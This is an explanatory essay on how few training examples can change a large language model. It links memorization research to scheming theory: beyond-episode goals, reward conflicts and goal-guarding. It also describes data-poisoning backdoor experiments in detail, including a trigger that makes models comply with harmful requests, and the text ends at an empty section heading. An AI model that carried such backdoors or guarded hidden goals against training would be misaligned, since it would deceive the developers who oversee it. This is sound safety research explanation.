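# How few training examples can change a large model, and what that implies for rare training signals

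## Rare reward conflicts and the frequency estimate

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, learn to produce text from an enormous number of examples. Experiments have repeatedly found that even a few hundred of those examples can matter. Researchers have planted a hidden behavior in models with 250 documents, undone a model's safety training with a handful of questions and answers, and changed a model's behavior on many kinds of questions by training it on one narrow kind. Other experiments found no such effects, or found them only under particular conditions.

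These findings bear on a question in AI safety theory. Suppose a model has acquired a goal about the distant future, while its developers reward it only for what it achieves within each training task. The goal and the reward favor the same behavior on most tasks, but occasionally they conflict, and training then works against the goal. If such conflicts are very rare, does the goal survive mostly intact? A natural estimate is that influence is proportional to frequency, so a conflict that appears in one task out of 100,000 should have about a hundred-thousandth of the influence. Whether this is right depends on how large models learn from rare signals.

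### How developers train a language model

A language model is built on a neural network, a set of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. These strengths are called weights, and they hold everything the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with more than 100 contributing experts, divides the making of a model into stages. Two of these stages, pretraining and post-training, change the weights on a large scale.

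In pretraining, developers feed the network text from across the internet and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. This takes billions or trillions of examples, and weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. In an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through post-training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

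Training adjusts the weights in small steps. The training program draws a batch of examples, scores the model's output on each, and computes a gradient, which gives, for each weight, the direction in which a tiny change would improve the score and how quickly the score would improve. It averages the gradient over the batch and moves all the weights a short distance in that direction. One such update is a gradient step, and the learning rate sets its length. In a batch of 1,000, a single unusual example counts for one thousandth of the average. If the other 999 don't affect the behavior in question, its contribution still reaches the weights.

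Post-training turns the base model into a usable product with far less data than pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on selected examples, often questions paired with good answers. A few thousand of these can change a model substantially, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although gains on narrow tests do not always carry over to harder capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. These small data sets made up all of the training at that stage, so their influence is less puzzling than that of a few examples mixed into a much larger data set.

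Reinforcement learning trains a model on grades instead of finished answers. The model attempts a task, a grader assigns a reward, and the update changes how likely the model is to produce the same tokens again. The grader may be an answer key, a set of software tests, or a second model that predicts human preferences. A survey, *LLM Post-Training* (2025), describes the update in terms of advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than a baseline. The update makes actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely.

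*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the details of one such run. For every question the model produced 16 answers, and the advantage of an answer was its reward minus the mean of the 16, divided by their standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and 15 of the 16 are right, the wrong answer has an advantage of about −3.9 and each right answer about +0.26. The wrong answer therefore has fifteen times as much weight in the update as any one right answer. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on the update.

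### Episodes, long-term goals and reward conflicts

An episode is a stretch of activity whose reward developers use to update the model for what it did in that stretch. In DeepSeek's run, an episode is one answer to one question, while for a coding agent it may be hours of work. The concept is central to *Scheming AIs* (2023), in which Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked whether advanced systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. He put the probability at roughly 25% for goal-directed models that understand their situation and are trained with baseline methods. He defines an episode as the span of time over which the gradients actively press a model to optimize, and warns that this may differ from whatever unit developers call an episode. He cites 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which very simple agents learned to optimize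 across episodes under an algorithm that accounts only for the current one.

A beyond-episode goal concerns outcomes after the episode ends, which the episode's reward does not measure. A model's goal horizon is how far into the future its goal extends. Carlsmith illustrates both with a model trained to collect gold coins. "Get gold coins in this episode" and "get gold coins over all time" lead to the same behavior as long as the model never has to choose between coins now and coins later. Both goals then earn the same reward, so training on reward alone does not favor either.

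A reward conflict is an episode in which acting on a beyond-episode goal earns less reward than ignoring it. For example, a coding agent might have 100 actions to repair a program, with a reward equal to the fraction of tests that the repaired program passes. If the agent has a goal about the state of the software next month, it may use 15 of its actions to write notes for a later run, run out of actions, and pass 90% of the tests instead of all of them. The notes may be worth 15 actions for the sake of next month's software, but the agent's reward is still 0.9 instead of 1.

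*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes forms that such conflicts could take in real training. Developers may have several copies of a model work on one codebase but grade each on its own subtask, so a copy that helps another does worse itself. A model may also leave clues for future episodes, which uses up actions and reasoning and may draw a penalty from a monitor. Carlsmith gives a starker example, in which a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century.

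Carlsmith gives two basic reasons not to expect beyond-episode goals. The gradients in training "do not directly pressure the model to have them", since by definition the reward does not depend on anything after the episode. The gradients also discourage such goals to the extent that the goals lead the model to give up reward on the episode. Both reasons apply however long the episode is. Even with month-long episodes, he observes, training exerts no direct pressure to care about distant galaxies in the year five trillion, and it would still penalize a model that sacrificed reward within the month for their sake. He does suspect that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, though he concedes that part of this intuition is hard to justify.

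Together, the two parts imply that training does not directly push against a beyond-episode goal that never reduces reward, so a model could keep such a goal through millions of ordinary episodes. Only reward conflicts can directly shorten the goal horizon, and their effect depends on how often they occur and how strongly each one changes the model.

On the first point, according to the LessWrong post, current training setups seem to lack these pressures, but that will probably change as developers train more instances together. Developers could also create conflicts on purpose. Carlsmith suggests offering the gold-coin model a chance to give up coins now for more coins later, and updating against it whenever it accepts. He expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. Afterwards, it might decline the trade to keep its goal from being changed, a strategy known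 as goal-guarding. Even when no explicit trade is offered, a model may score slightly lower if it spends effort on consequences that the reward does not measure. If so, obvious conflicts may be rare while subtle ones are common, and counting only the obvious ones would understate the pressure.

How strongly a conflict affects the model depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, the room that training leaves for behavior that earns less than the maximum reward. He compares low slack to a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind, and high slack to one that lets employees drink at lunch as long as they sometimes bring in some profit. In 2023 he guessed that reinforcement learning leaves more slack than pretraining. The size of the lost reward doesn't seem to be the only factor, because DeepSeek's formula divides by the spread of rewards among the 16 answers. If 15 answers earn exactly 1.00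 and one earns 0.99, the lower one gets the same −3.9 as a complete failure would. If the rewards vary widely for unrelated reasons, a loss of 0.01 has almost no effect.

### Examples, exposures and share

The word "rare" can refer to several quantities, and people often switch between them when arguing about rare training signals. An example is one distinct item of training data, such as a document, a question with its answer, or a reinforcement learning task. An exposure is one use of an example in training, so ten passes over one document make ten exposures. The count is the number of exposures of a given kind in a training run, and the share is the fraction of all exposures in the run that are of that kind.

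DeepSeek's figures show how much the number of distinct examples, the number of episodes and the share of training can differ. Each gradient step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of 512 episodes, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes over the questions. That is about 5.3 million episodes from roughly 208,000 distinct questions, with about 26 episodes per question. If exactly one question had produced a reward conflict, there would have been one distinct example, about 26 episodes and a share of about 1 in 208,000.

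Count and share also respond differently when developers lengthen a run. If a run contains 100 reward conflicts, doubling its length with ordinary tasks keeps the count at 100 and halves the share, while doubling it with the same mixture of tasks raises the count to 200 and leaves the share unchanged. Data that made up 0.001% of training could therefore have included ten examples or ten million, depending on the length of the run. The number of distinct examples matters too. A hundred tasks that each pose a conflict in a different setting plausibly teach something more general than one task repeated a hundred times, which a model might memorize.

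Under a scheme like DeepSeek's, a task with a reward conflict affects the weights only if the model acts on its long-term goal in some attempts and ignores it in others. If all 16 attempts ignore the goal, or all 16 lose the same amount of reward by pursuing it, their rewards are equal and the advantages are zero. The number of conflicts that affect the weights may therefore be well below the number in the data.

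### Two regimes

Under the naive frequency estimate, a training signal matters in proportion to its share of the training data, so reward conflicts that occur in 1 episode in 100,000 would have negligible influence. The estimate is partly right, because a batch average treats all episodes alike before any weighting by advantage, which makes the average push per gradient step proportional to the signal's share. But it leaves out how these pushes accumulate over thousands of steps.

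A toy model, which does not come from any of the works named above, illustrates the difference. Let *p* be the probability that an episode is a reward conflict, *g* the gradient from one conflict toward a shorter goal horizon, and *h* the learning rate. Because the training program averages over the batch, the expected push per gradient step is *h·p·g*. Let *x* be the total shortening so far, starting from zero.

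If nothing pulls back, the pushes add up. After *T* steps the expected shortening is

*x* = *T·h·p·g*

With *B* episodes per batch, the run contains *T·B·p* conflicts, so the same total equals the number of conflicts times *h·g/B*. With the batch size and learning rate fixed, adding ordinary episodes to the run therefore lowers the share of conflicts, *p*, without changing the total.

Now let other training undo a fraction *k* of the accumulated change at every step. The shortening then follows

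*x*(next step) = *x* + *h·p·g* − *k·x*

It grows until the push and the pull are equal, then levels off at *h·p·g/k*. This level depends on the share *p* but not on the length of the run. In effect, the model retains only the conflicts from the most recent 1/*k* steps.

A run of 10 million episodes in batches of 1,000 has 10,000 gradient steps, about as many as DeepSeek's run. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, the run contains about 100 reward conflicts, or one per 100 batches on average. The table shows the expected shortening at the end of the run for several strengths of the pull, in units of *h·g*/1,000, the shift that a single conflict causes in its batch. It also includes two longer runs, one with the same number of conflicts and one with the same share of conflicts.

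| Run | No pull (*k* = 0) | *k* = 0.0001 | *k* = 0.001 | *k* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million episodes, 100 conflicts | 100 | 63 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 million episodes, 100 conflicts | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 million episodes, 1,000 conflicts | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

Without a pull, ten times as many conflicts have ten times the effect, and 90 million additional ordinary episodes make no difference. With *k* at 0.001 or 0.01, diluting the conflicts tenfold cuts their effect tenfold, and a longer run with the same mixture doesn't increase it. With *k* at 0.0001, the value of 63 lies in between because the model retains conflicts for about 10,000 steps, the whole length of the shorter run. So whether the number of conflicts or their share of the data determines the effect depends on how the length of the run compares with 1/*k*, and the same kind of model could fall on either side.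 These values are averages, so with *k* at 0.01 and one conflict per 100 batches, the actual value jumps by one unit at each conflict and then decays toward zero until the next.

Ordinary episodes could pull a model back after reward conflicts change it. They may overwrite the changes, since all of a model's behavior draws on the same weights, or reward habits of long-range planning that go together with a long goal horizon. Developers sometimes add an explicit restraint as well. DeepSeek's training objective penalized departures from a reference model, but every 400 steps the company replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. Such a penalty can slow a drift without returning the model to where it started. Carlsmith's argument suggests that the pull on goals is weak. If ordinary episodes exert no direct pressure toward beyond-episode goals, they do not directly restore a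 long horizon that a conflict has shortened. They could still do so indirectly, but the argument gives no way to estimate the size of that effect.

The toy model makes other simplifications that matter. It holds *g* constant, but a model that has stopped acting on its goal in conflicts incurs no further penalty, even if it still has the goal. It also assumes that each conflict pushes on the goal horizon itself, when a real model might learn only to set the goal aside in situations that resemble the conflict. Finally, the size of the toy model's unit is unknown. A hundred units could be a trivial change or a drastic one, so even a model without any pull might keep its goal nearly intact after 100 conflicts. The regimes describe how an effect grows or shrinks as the data change, but only experiments can show how large it is.

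Experiments can tell the regimes apart. Researchers can keep the number of examples of one unusual kind fixed while adding other data, or keep their share fixed while lengthening the run, and see whether the effect depends on the number or the share. Several studies on poisoned data and fine-tuning varied one or the other, mostly for reasons unrelated to long-term goals. Do large models, as developers train them, behave more like the column with no pull or the columns on the right?

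## What a model keeps from a text it has seen once

In the toy model, each reward conflict shifts a model a little, and later training may undo part of the shift. Both assumptions are easier to test with ordinary text than with rewards. Researchers can train a language model once on a new passage, then measure what it retains immediately and after many more gradient steps.

### Early evidence

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that came from only one document. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, gives a definition that dates from that work. A string is *k*-eidetic if some prompt leads the model to reproduce it and it appears in no more than *k* training examples. A 1-eidetic string doesn't prove that one exposure can be enough, because the definition ignores repetition within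 an example, so a string that one document repeats fifty times still qualifies. The definition also doesn't establish that the model learned the string from that document.

A theoretical argument led to a similar conclusion. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, asked why accurate image classifiers fit nearly all of their training labels, including those of odd and mislabeled pictures. A category such as "bird" contains many subpopulations, such as a particular species photographed from a particular angle, and most of them are rare. In a data set of *n* examples, some subpopulations therefore appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation has a true frequency near 1/*n*, memorizing its one label improves accuracy on later examples from it. If it is far rarer, memorizing the label brings almost no benefit. A learner cannot distinguish these cases from one example, so it has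 to memorize both kinds to be accurate.

Feldman defines the memorization of a label as a difference between two probabilities:

mem = Pr[correct on the example after training with it] − Pr[correct on the example after training without it]

He also calculates how much error a learner adds by not memorizing. In his example, a learner draws 50,000 samples from 50,000 kinds of case, and the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the samples are then the only one of their kind, and failing to fit any one of these adds at least 0.47/*n* to the learner's expected error, where *n* is the number of samples. A learner that doesn't fit such data well has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the lowest achievable.

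On this account, one rare example can determine a learner's predictions for a whole subpopulation while hardly affecting its other predictions. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that memorized rare cases also help a model with new combinations of their features. However, Feldman's result concerns labels, which are much shorter than passages of text. Image classifiers also typically train on each picture many times, so learning from one example is not the same as learning from one exposure.

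### One new passage in one batch

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested single exposures directly. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose checkpoints and training data order are public. From one checkpoint, they continued pretraining two copies of a model on the same data, except that for one copy they replaced a few sequences with new passages. The other copy was a control that showed what the model would have produced without those passages. The new passages were 100 stretches of 256 tokens from web pages newer than the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. The researchers also made a version of each passage with its tokens shuffled.

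To measure recital, they prompted the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from the passage and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. The score was the most tokens the model got right before its first error on any prompt.

The single-exposure test used models of 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (weights), taken after 80,000 gradient steps of pretraining. Each run put one passage in the first batch, continued training on ordinary data for 200 steps, and measured every 10 steps how much of the passage the model could recite. The test covered 16 passages and their shuffled versions. With 128 sequences in a batch, the larger model recited 12 ± 3.7 tokens at its peak, perhaps nine words. The peak came 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because the training algorithm uses momentum, which carries part of each gradient over into later updates. With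 smaller batches of 8 or 32 sequences, the models recited longer stretches. They recited about 5 tokens of the shuffled passages, regardless of batch size or model size.

The model may have stored even fewer than 12 tokens, because the score is the best result from hundreds of prompts and a good model will guess some continuations correctly. In a separate experiment with a model of 160 million parameters, the control copy predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other copy recited.

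The set-up also favored memorization. The learning rate was about twice what Pythia used at that stage of pretraining, and the training algorithm started without its accumulated state, which gives the first few batches unusual influence. Batches had fewer and shorter sequences than the 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens used in Pythia's pretraining, so a 224-token passage made up 1/128 of its batch, against about 1/9,400 in pretraining. Huang and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that models smaller than 6.9 billion parameters can store an arbitrary passage word for word after seeing it once in pretraining.

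That left the apparent counterexamples to explain. The researchers sampled a million sequences from the Pile and found about 9,000 from which the 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite at least 32 tokens. In a subsample of these, 94% had a frequency of at least 1 in 5 million examples, or about 20 occurrences in a corpus of 98 million. They examined the remaining 6% by hand and sorted them into four patterns:

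- Templates (54%) have fixed wording around a few slots, and the prompt usually supplies what goes in the slots. Short functions in program code that read or set a value are typical.
- Variations (21%) are copies of a common text with different spacing, punctuation or wording, such as a psalm with verse numbers in the middle of its lines. An exact search counts such a copy once, however often the model has met the text in other forms.
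- Induction (17%) covers text that continues a regularity in the prompt, such as rows of consecutive numbers.
- Compositions (8%) combine frequent pieces by a rule that the prompt makes clear, such as a list of drug names followed by their abbreviations.

In some of these cases, a checkpoint saved before the sequence appeared in training could already produce it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that Liu and colleagues have since found cases of models completing texts they had never seen word for word.

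Better models memorize more. Huang and colleagues compared checkpoints from 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps, inserting passages repeatedly, once in every 10,000 or 50,000 examples. The later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches. The 2.8-billion-parameter model also reproduced more after 20 exposures than the 160-million-parameter model did after 40. They attribute this to general language ability, which lets a model store part of a passage and fill in the rest. When they copied internal activations from a model that had seen a passage into a control that had not, the control produced the next one or two tokens of the passage. In more than half of these cases, the control could do so with a component it had learned from ordinary text.

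### Three measures of a trace

Recital is a demanding test, because to recite 50 tokens a model has to rank the right token first 50 times in a row. If it has a 90% chance of doing so for each token, independently of the others, it recites all 50 in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99%, it succeeds in about 60%. A text can therefore have a considerable effect on a model long before the model can recite it.

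The most sensitive measure is loss, which is lower the more probable the model finds a text. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* that one exposure lowers the loss. They resumed pretraining OLMo, another family of open models, from several checkpoints, inserted passages about fictional entities, and recorded the model's probability for key phrases after every step. The probability rose immediately after an exposure, then declined. The first exposure to a passage raised it more than later ones did, and the gain was larger in a 7-billion-parameter model than in one with 1 billion. The gain was no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 170 billion. This is compatible with later Pythia checkpoints reciting more if a better model finds a new passage more probable to begin with and so needs a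 smaller gain to recite it.

Loss can drop a lot during fine-tuning. Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, noticed that a model they were training on multiple-choice science questions seemed to memorize questions after seeing them once. A companion piece, Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*, describes the loss as falling in steps and reports a simple replication. The loss would fall this way if the model recognized most questions on its second pass. Both reports are informal, though, and each question in a small set of similar ones has far more weight than a document has in pretraining.

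In membership inference, someone with access to a model tries to work out whether a given text was in its training data. This is a harder test than a comparison of losses, because the trace has to stand out from the natural differences between texts. A plain sentence has a low loss whether or not the model has seen it. To measure this in *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts into the data, choosing at random whether each would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

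The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, using the best of four detection methods in each case. Each number is the probability that a random text from the training data gets a higher score than a random text the model never saw, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Inserted text | 1 exposure | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-known books | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.813 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
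| Biographies | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Test questions | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After one exposure, detection is barely better than guessing. If the scores of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.545 means that the exposure moved the average score by about 0.16 standard deviations, and 0.58 means about 0.29. These shifts are too small to identify an individual text, but comparing a thousand seen texts with a thousand unseen ones would normally reveal them. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying training dynamics, similarly concludes that most sequences in large-scale pretraining leave no detectable trace, citing detection methods that barely beat guessing on Pythia. Given the loss measurements, "no detectable trace" should be read as a statement about individual texts.

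With Wikipedia passages, the loss of the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on the smaller corpus was significantly different after 4 exposures, but differences in recital appeared only at 16. Still, one exposure sometimes changed the models' answers. Models trained on 100 billion tokens did better on questions from three test sets that had appeared once in their data. On two of these tests, the model's answer is the option with the lowest loss, so a small drop in loss can change the answer.

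These models are small by current standards. The 8-billion-parameter Hubble model memorized more than the smaller one after the same number of exposures, which suggests that a frontier model would retain more from each exposure. But frontier developers use far more data, which weakens the memory of any one text. In *Apertus* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model recited none of the book passages inserted between 1 and 128 times. Its developers had trained it with a loss that skips selected tokens to prevent recital, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary training.

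### Learning a fact

A model that has memorized a sentence may not be able to answer a question about it. Chang and colleagues tested models on a sentence from each passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a statement that required combining several sentences from the passage. Exposure to the passage improved results most on the original sentence and least on the combined statement. When the researchers inserted ten different paraphrases instead of ten identical copies, the gap in improvement between the original sentence and its paraphrase almost disappeared.

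The Hubble biographies give a rough idea of how many exposures a model needs to recall a detail. An 8-billion-parameter model that saw 16 identical copies of a biography in 100 billion tokens picked out a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy when the question supplied most of the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the question gave only the person's name. Another model of the same size, trained on varied wordings of the biographies, did better on these name-only questions than the model trained on exact copies, at least when the number of exposures was high.

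Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, found the same advantage for variety in fine-tuning. They described invented events in documents of several styles, such as news articles and blog posts, and also in structured fact sheets. They then fine-tuned models on batches that were 95% ordinary web text, with either the documents or the fact sheets making up the rest. The models memorized the fact sheets almost at once, but the fact sheets improved their answers to multiple-choice questions the least. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because there were far fewer fact sheets than documents and the models saw each one many more times. Accuracy also rose, though by less, on questions about events left out of the training data, so the models had learned something about the general character of the invented material as well as particular facts.

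Repeating a text has diminishing returns for memorization. *Uncovering Latent Memories* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2024) and *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) both report that the probability of memorizing a sequence rises roughly with the logarithm of its number of exposures, so going from 10 exposures to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. Neither the naive frequency estimate nor the toy model, in which every conflict pushes equally hard, accounts for this.

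### How fast the trace fades

Chang and colleagues describe forgetting as a power law in the number of training steps, so a trace fades quickly at first and more slowly later. To match this, the toy model's constant *k* would have to be large for a fresh trace and small for an old one. A language model could then lose most of the effect of a recent exposure but keep some of it for a long time. Repeating identical passages produced larger gains than using paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and the two were about equal 2,000 steps after the start of the experiment.

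The Hubble models allow a direct test of whether a text's count or its share of the corpus matters. The corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens contained the same insertions, so each text appeared equally often in both, but its share was five times smaller in the larger one. On nearly all tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus memorized less at the same number of exposures. The toy model's column without any pull is therefore wrong for memorized text. Timing also mattered. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not retained them. Inserting them only during the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them over the whole run.

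Larger batches made the OLMo models more resistant to forgetting. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* reports that they also increased recital in 1-billion-parameter models, mainly for sequences seen more than 32 times. Huang and colleagues found that larger batches reduced recital of sequences seen only once. These results are compatible. A large batch dilutes the effect of a passage seen once, but with a fixed amount of data it also means fewer gradient steps, and so less forgetting, between repeated exposures.

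A model that can't recite a text may still retain a trace of it. Duan and colleagues found that sequences a model appeared not to have memorized when it first saw them could surface later in training, even though the model hadn't seen them again. One possible reason is that the model's general language ability had improved, so a weaker trace was enough to reconstruct the text.

### Recital and disposition

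A model can store a text without tending to recite it. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) collected passages that Llama 3.1 8B could recite and trained it to prefer paraphrases of them. The share of book excerpts it closely reproduced fell from 15.6% to 1.6%. They also trained the post-trained Tülu 3 version of the model to obey a line in its instructions that either permitted or forbade copying. It then closely reproduced 16.1% of web excerpts when the line permitted copying and 7.6% when the line forbade it. The weights held the same texts in both conditions, so the instruction changed how often the model reproduced them.

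A goal horizon, if a model has one, is more like the tendency to recite a text than like the stored text. Recital experiments are a poor guide to how much one exposure can change such a tendency, and they can overstate or understate the effect. They may understate it because a new passage starts out very improbable, whereas an agent deciding whether to write notes for a later run may be nearly indifferent. If one exposure shifts the log-odds of a choice by 0.2, a choice that the agent made half the time rises to 55%, but one that it made 0.1% of the time rises only to 0.12%.

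They may also overstate it, because what a model learns from a text may not extend beyond that text. In Hubble, adding test questions to the training data mostly did not improve accuracy on other questions from the same tests. When the researchers added questions from one of these tests in multiple-choice format and then asked them in fill-in format, accuracy fell as the number of exposures grew. Training on narrow data can shift behavior broadly in other circumstances, but memorizing a single passage is not evidence of such a shift.

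A single reward conflict should therefore leave a small trace, as long as its reward differs from that of the other attempts at the same task. The memorization experiments give no reason to think that one conflict alone could noticeably shorten a goal horizon. A series of conflicts might do more if each arrives before the trace of the last has faded, and if conflicts in different settings reinforce a single tendency the way different wordings reinforce a single fact.

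## The 250 poisoned documents

Backdoor experiments come close to testing such a series. Researchers add examples to a model's training data that pair a trigger, such as an unusual string of characters, with a behavior the model would not otherwise show. Apart from this pairing, the examples differ from one another. A model that learns the pairing shows the behavior only when the trigger is present. The attack success rate is the percentage of triggered prompts on which the behavior appears. Researchers call the planted examples poisoned because most of this work is about sabotage. Anyone can publish text that later enters a training corpus. Backdoors are also useful for studying rare signals. The trigger usually occurs nowhere else in the data, so a model's response to it can only come from the planted examples, and the researchers know exactly how many there are.

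### A fixed number in a growing corpus

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is more text than an attacker could plausibly control. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents instead. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

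The researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for matching data to model size, so the corpora ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount, which made eight combinations of model and corpus size and lowered the smallest corpus to 6 billion tokens. For each combination, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the corpus at random positions and trained each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

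Each poisoned document consisted of the beginning of an ordinary text, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned from these documents would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. To test this, the researchers had each model continue the same prompts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of the output. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable. They considered the backdoor to work if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because text is noticeably degraded after a rise that large.

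With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work. With 250, it worked at every model size and amount of training data tested, with a final rise in perplexity above 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers did not see the roughly twentyfold weaker effect in the larger model that the naive frequency estimate predicts.

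Three document counts give only a coarse picture, though. If the number a model needs had doubled between the smallest and the largest corpus, say from 110 to 220, the same counts would have failed and succeeded. The training curves are more informative. Because the poisoned documents were at random positions, a model given 500 of them had been trained on about 250 by the midpoint of its run, so the researchers could compare models by the number seen so far. The backdoors emerged after similar numbers at all sizes, and with 500 documents the ranges of all the runs overlapped throughout training.

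The design also ties corpus size to model size. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest model, but larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn something. Only the extra runs with the two smallest models vary the amount of clean data while holding model size constant, and they cover a fourfold range. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that additional clean data may slightly weaken the effect of the poisoned documents, and that larger models' greater sensitivity may offset this. The near-constant number could therefore result from these two effects canceling out.

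Even so, the result resembles the toy model's column without any pull, where only the number of conflicts matters. In the Hubble experiments, by contrast, the same insertions left weaker memories in a corpus five times as large. Those experiments tested the details of individual texts, and ordinary text interferes with the memory of such details because it contains other names and dates in similar sentences. All 250 poisoned documents taught one association, and the clean data didn't contain the trigger, so nothing in it taught the model to respond to the trigger differently. This difference probably explains much of the gap, though neither team varied it directly.

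### Switching to German

Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, because the model only has to stop doing what it normally does. Souly and colleagues therefore also taught a model to switch from English to German after the trigger. To save computing time, they resumed pretraining Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model from a checkpoint halfway through, with the original batch size of 1,024 sequences. In runs of 300 gradient steps, they varied the share of poisoned sequences from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success rates were similar across runs after the same number of poisoned sequences, even though the runs with low shares had by then trained on far more clean data. Without the trigger, the model kept writing English.

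They also tested whether earlier clean training makes a model harder to change. They took Pythia checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of 143,000 and trained each on batches of only poisoned sequences, at the same learning rate. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches, even though the last checkpoint had about four times as much pretraining as the first.

Those four batches held 4,096 poisoned sequences, and packing them together seems to be part of the reason the number is so far above 250. When the researchers filled 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch with poisoned sequences, the attack needed more poisoned sequences in total to reach the same success rate with denser batches. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and packing the sequences into fewer batches provides fewer steps.

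In the toy model, ten conflicts in one batch have the same total effect as ten conflicts spread over ten batches. Real training probably differs partly because the usual training algorithms rescale each update, so a batch with five times as many poisoned sequences doesn't move the weights five times as far. Each poisoned sequence had less effect only when a batch contained many of them. This should hardly affect a rare reward conflict, which would usually be the only one in its batch.

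### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data much more in fine-tuning. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned it to comply when the trigger followed a request. Each data set contained ordinary questions with answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, which were harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. There were always as many refusals as poisoned examples. The researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and trained for one pass over the shuffled data, with 32 examples per batch.

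The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The small remaining effect of the data set's size can be seen in a formula that the researchers fitted to the results. If *n* is the size of the data set and *b* the number of poisoned examples, then

*success rate* = 0.86 · *n*^(−*q*), where *q* = 0.86^*b*

Each additional poisoned example shrinks *q* by 14%, which moves the success rate closer to its ceiling of 86%. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives 61% for a data set of 1,000 and 49% for one of 100,000. With 50, it gives 86% and 85%. A data set a hundred times larger needs only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas might fit as well and that slightly different data could produce a different one, so the formula shouldn't be used outside the range they tested.

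The researchers found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. In a German-switching version of the experiment, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For harmful requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama. The researchers couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

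None of the clean examples contained the trigger, so adding more of them never directly contradicted the pairing. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn a rare association amid a lot of unrelated data. They don't show what would happen if the trigger regularly appeared with normal behavior.

### Learning rate and order

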